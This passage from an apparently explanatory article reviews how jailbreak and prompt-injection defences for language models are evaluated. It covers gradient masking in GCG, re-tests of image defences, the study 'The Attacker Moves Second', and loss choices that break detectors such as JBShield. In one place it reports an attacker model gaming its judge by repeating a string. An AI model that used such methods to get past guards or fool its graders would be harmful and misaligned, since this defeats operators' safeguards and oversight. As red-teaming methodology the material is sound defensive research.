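Suppose the bookshop's guard computes a raw score $z$, converts it to a probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and blocks any prompt with $s \ge 0.5$. The current suffix gives $z = 20$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $s$ then rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative $s(1-s)$ is zero. A better suffix with $z = 18$ gives the same result. GCG therefore has no gradient to rank swaps with, and a random search that compares probabilities can't detect the improvement. An attacker who reads $z$ sees that it has fallen by 2 and knows that the prompt will get through once $z$ falls below zero.

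The guard blocks exactly the same prompts in both cases. The attacks differ only in which number the attacker looks at, so the failure of the first attack is no evidence about how many prompts get through.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of image defences

Research on image classifiers had this problem first. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences using only well-known techniques. In most cases, they reduced accuracy under attack to that of an undefended model.

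One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients by design. It kept only the largest values in each network layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to a picture changed the predictions abruptly. Three others each combined several models.

The first of these trained each model to predict one bit of a code assigned to the picture's category, in the hope that the code would correct the errors of any single model. Its developers reported 57% accuracy under attack, and nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. The second figure should have been a warning that the attack was not working, because a change that large can turn any picture plain grey, leaving nothing to classify. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a numerically unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms. They removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, which brought accuracy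 below 20%, and repeated attempts brought it below 5%.

The second, Ensemble Diversity, trained its models to disagree about the wrong answers and added up their probabilities. The original attacks had stopped too early, after ten steps, and nothing in the design masked gradients. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack, with each row adding to the one before.

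| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Further attempts on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The third, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three models that stored their numbers at different precision. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran a 100-step attack on the average of the three models' probabilities. A loss based on this average doesn't match a majority vote, in which two models can outvote the third, so they expected to need a better one. But this attack cut accuracy to 1.5%, even with a much tighter limit on changes to the picture than in the original test.

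Tramèr and colleagues also note that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence, so when the two perform alike, the adaptive attack is probably a poor fit. Against a defence that blends each picture with randomly chosen others, the two attacks left accuracies of about 57% and 63%. A corrected attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% for the same model without the defence. By this standard, the adaptive test of SmoothLLM should have prompted a second attempt, because the adapted suffixes did no better than ordinary ones.

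The 13 cases show that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a defence works, even for images, where an attacker can make small changes and gradient attacks are reliable when researchers set them up properly. With text, an attacker can only swap whole tokens, so a failure has more possible explanations. The cases do not, however, show that every defence fails.

### Twelve defences for language models

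*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, repeated the exercise for language models. It covers 12 defences and four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, search with a language model, and human participants, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the papers that proposed them had reported rates near zero.

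| Defences | Uses a second model? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | No | 95–99% |
| Training against known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | No | 96–100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Yes | 71–94% |
| Data Sentinel | Yes | Over 80% |
| MELON | No, runs one model twice | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

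The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the study used each defence's own benchmark where it could. The filter figures use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, and the MELON figures use Llama-3.3-70B.

Five of the 12 defences use a second model, and none changes decoding. The study tested all five, and MELON, against prompt injection. The only defences it tested against jailbreaks were RPO and Circuit Breakers, which each protect a single model. The results therefore apply directly to guard models but only by analogy to SafeDecoding or consensus sampling. The study didn't test any system that mixes the predictions of several models.

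The attacks on the five defences still resemble what an attacker would need against a guarded chatbot. For the filters, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if that model fails. The attacker model's reward was the sum of a target-task term and a weighted secret-key term, which is a joint loss used without any gradients.

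Guarded pipelines have shown the same weakness. In one study, attack success rose from 0% to 71% once the attack was designed for the whole pipeline.

#### How much weight a failed gradient attack can bear

The study used GCG on only one defence, RPO, where its success rate was 96% (reinforcement learning reached 98%). It describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommends attacks that work on the text directly. This judgement is based on experience, since the study didn't compare gradients with other methods across the 12 defences. Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests suggest that a well-designed method can still gain some benefit from gradients. But if experienced attackers don't expect GCG to work reliably, its failure is only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

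Other automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. People and an automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one human participant succeeded on every one. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, so most of the advantage came from having many people try different ideas. The search also had only one run for each combination, and its results varied a lot between runs. A developer who runs one automated search and finds nothing could therefore easily have missed an attack that a large group of people would find.

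#### Where the defences did better

Some defences had partial success that the headline figure does not show. With GPT-5 Mini as the main model, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. PIGuard also reduced the search's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%, and a filter that blocks so much ordinary work will also block some attacks.

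The study also left out defences that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material. The attack can't succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text can't influence the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, and they address prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Still, they show that a defence can hold because of how a system is built, without relying on a model's judgement.

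### Defences that held in their developers' tests

Some newer defences have held up when their own developers attacked them. One of the better cases is SafeInt, which works inside a single model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts produce different hidden states from plain harmful requests, which the model would refuse. SafeInt learns a small correction at layer 12 that moves the hidden states of jailbreak prompts towards those of the plain requests, while leaving other prompts mostly alone.

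The correction is a smooth function, so GCG can run on the defended model with an exact gradient. Wu and colleagues did this on Vicuna-7B, using two sets of 50 requests. Without the defence, GCG had an ASR of 90% on one set and 74% on the other. When they optimised the suffixes on the defended model, the ASR was 0% on both. AutoDAN reached 0% and 6%.

This is a much better test than transferring suffixes from an undefended model. The attack clearly works without the defence, it had access to the whole system, and nothing obviously masked the gradient. The main weakness is that, as far as the paper describes, the attack was ordinary GCG run with the defence on, and its loss had no term for the difference in hidden states that SafeInt relies on. TAP also reached 8% on the first set without any reported adaptation, so the adaptive GCG attack was not the strongest in the paper. A natural next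 step would be to run TAP against the defended model.

#### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Attacks on JBShield show how much the choice of loss can matter. JBShield computes two scores from the model's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. When Derya and Sunar ran ordinary GCG with its usual target phrase, the suffixes didn't evade the detector. They then tried three other objectives on 100 requests to Llama-3-8B.

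| Objective | Suffixes produced | ASR as reported | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower the detector's harmful-content score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Lowering one of JBShield's two scores was enough to break it, because the detector flags a prompt only when both are high. An evaluator who had tried only the attack in the first row would have concluded that JBShield was fairly robust. The last column is calculated from the others because the reported ASR excludes requests for which the search produced no suffix. Over all 100 requests, the combined objective did no better than targeting the detector score alone.

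JBShield's second component adjusts the hidden states to steer the model back towards refusing. With this switched on, the combined attack's reported ASR fell to 30.7%, or 27 of 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the hidden states of the prompt's last five tokens line up with a direction associated with refusal, at each of three layers. It flags a prompt if the resulting 15 numbers differ from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that had been optimised against JBShield. The more successful of two attacks on RTV itself reached an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

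As printed, the loss behind that 7% includes a term that works against the attack. The term is meant to make prompts look harmless, and it equals a constant divided by the squared distance from the harmless prompts. GCG minimises its loss, and this term shrinks as the distance grows, so it favours suffixes that look less like harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the term, and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. The formula may only be a misprint, but if the code matches it, a corrected attack could do considerably better.

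Simpler attacks may already do so. RTV detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN, though neither attack was adapted to it. Some of the undetected prompts would presumably have failed to get a harmful answer, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 7%. But they suggest that GCG was the wrong attack for judging RTV's robustness. The study also covers only one model.

#### SelfGrader

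SelfGrader's results need a different kind of caution. On undefended Llama-3-8B, the six main attacks that Zhang and colleagues used had an average ASR of 9.98%, with AutoDAN at 2% and GCG at 13%. SelfGrader reduced the average to 0.11%, but attacks this weak couldn't have shown much difference between a good guard and a mediocre one.

The share of attack prompts that get past the guard is more informative here, because it doesn't depend on whether the main model would have refused anyway. SelfGrader let through 2.5% of them, compared with 70% for Llama Guard.

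Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks that rewrite their prompts in response to the model and the guard. SelfGrader's average ASR was about 40 percentage points below Llama Guard's, so the same attacks must have succeeded at least 40% of the time with Llama Guard in place. This is a useful control because it shows that the attacks could defeat a guard. But none of the listed attacks adds SelfGrader's grade to its loss, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield's score.

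### Limited attackers and the cost of an attack

Developers can fairly object that most real attackers don't have the weights, thousands of queries or a cluster of GPUs. Like a lock or a password, a defence that a well-equipped research team can break might still stop nearly everyone else.

But this changes the claim from "no attack works" to "attacks take too much effort", which requires measuring that effort. One failed attack gives only a lower bound on the effort that particular attack needs, and doesn't rule out easier methods. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, so limited knowledge didn't protect the system for long.

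The same study also reports how many queries the attack needed, although it was designed to test whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the protection somewhat. Even so, 46 queries is a small number for an automated attack.

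MELON looked more effective in the human competition on one model. When participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. If those rates held for a typical attacker, they would need about 250 attempts per success instead of 9. That might be enough for an operator who blocks accounts after a few suspicious prompts. On one version of GPT-5, however, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON, so the benefit depended heavily on the model or on who took part.

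The reported 13-fold increase in steps for RTV does not account for how often the attack fails. An attacker who uses 514.5 steps per request and succeeds on 7% of requests needs about 7,350 steps per success. The figure for JBShield is about 74, so on these numbers a success against RTV took roughly 100 times as many steps. That would be a more impressive result than the paper's 13-fold increase if the attack had been a good one. Successful runs averaged only 181 steps, so an attacker could use far fewer steps by giving up early.

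*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence shouldn't count as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for protecting something very dangerous, since a single successful attack may be enough to cause the harm. For milder harms, a defence that delays each request by a day could still be useful. In either case, readers can judge whether a defence is adequate only if its developers report how much computing time an attack takes, what access it needs, and how that time changes when the attacker reuses work from earlier requests.

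### What a sound evaluation needs

These cases suggest a fairly short list of things to look for.

The attack search should run against the full system, with every component switched on. The evaluators should also show that the same attack, with the same budget, works on the undefended model. Otherwise, a low success rate may only mean the attack was weak, as several of the attacks on Llama-3-8B were in the SelfGrader study.

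The evaluators should then remove components one at a time and attack each reduced version separately. Adding a component can even make a defence worse. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that combined adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) with a method that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The combination kept 32% accuracy, whereas adversarial training alone kept more than 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak for the combined system.

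A random-proposal control replaces the gradient's shortlist of token swaps with random ones and leaves everything else unchanged. If GCG beats this control on the undefended model but not on the defended one, the defence is probably masking the gradient. If GCG doesn't beat the control on either model, the experiment has in effect tested a random search, and the attack's failure provides very little evidence about gradients.

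A paper evaluating a defence should state what access the attacker had and how many steps, queries and restarts it used. Reporting results at several budgets also helps, because only the trend across budgets can show whether a search has run long enough. The accuracy of Ensemble Diversity, for example, was still falling at 50 steps and had levelled off by 250.

Success rates also need confidence intervals. Attacks on SafeInt succeeded 0 out of 50 times on each set, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%, or 3.6% if the two sets are pooled. These limits apply only to the attacks that were tested.

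#### Errors by the judge

Low success rates are especially sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose 2% of the bookshop's answers really give away an ending, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 5% of the other answers. The measured ASR is then 6.9%, and more than two-thirds of the apparent successes are false. If the judge instead missed half of the real successes and made no other mistakes, the measured ASR would be 1%.

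A judge's errors may not affect both sides of a comparison equally. In one case from 2026, switching to a better judge changed one success rate from 16.8% to 17.2% and the other from 40.8% to 18.4%. Repeating the experiment with more requests would have made the first result look more precise without correcting it.

Optimisation makes this worse, because an attack that receives the judge's score can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker model working on StruQ raised its score by repeating a string many times, without achieving anything of interest. The researchers therefore checked every reported success by hand. Evaluators should also check a sample of the apparent failures, since a judge that misses harmful answers makes a defence look better than it is.

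#### Four defences against these criteria

The table applies the criteria to four of the defences from earlier sections. "Open" means that the results discussed there don't settle the point.

| Criterion | SafeDecoding | SafeSpec | TrajGuard | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack targets the full system | No, GCG used the base model | Open | Open | No jailbreak test, but a proof covers every input if enough models stay safe |
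| Attack works without the defence | Yes, 100% on Vicuna | Partly, over 30% with prompt-based defences | Open | Yes, a plain mixture fails a third of the time |
| Components tested separately | Partly, 8% for the expert alone and 4% for the system | Open | Open | Partly, one to four rounds |
| Random-proposal control | No | Open | Open | Not applicable |
| Access and budget | White-box access to the base model, original GCG settings | Open | Open | The bound holds for any attacker |
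| Uncertainty | 2 of 50 requests, interval 0.5–14% | Open | Open | 0 of 30 pictures, interval up to 12% |
| Judge | Phrase list and GPT-4 rating, which sometimes disagree | Open | GPT-4o, with partly harmful answers counted as defended | Not a problem, since the planted card number is known |

SafeDecoding has the most informative results of the three defences without a proof, but its tests also have the clearest gap, because they omit GCG run on the combined score. That attack would take roughly twice the usual computation. For TrajGuard, the equivalent test would add the running score to the loss and use a target text long enough to trigger the alarm. For SafeSpec, the attack would include the safety score and be repeated over enough random draws to give a stable average.

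Consensus sampling needs a different test, because its proof holds only while enough of the models remain safe. Nobody has measured how often a prompt optimised against all the models at once leaves too few of them safe.
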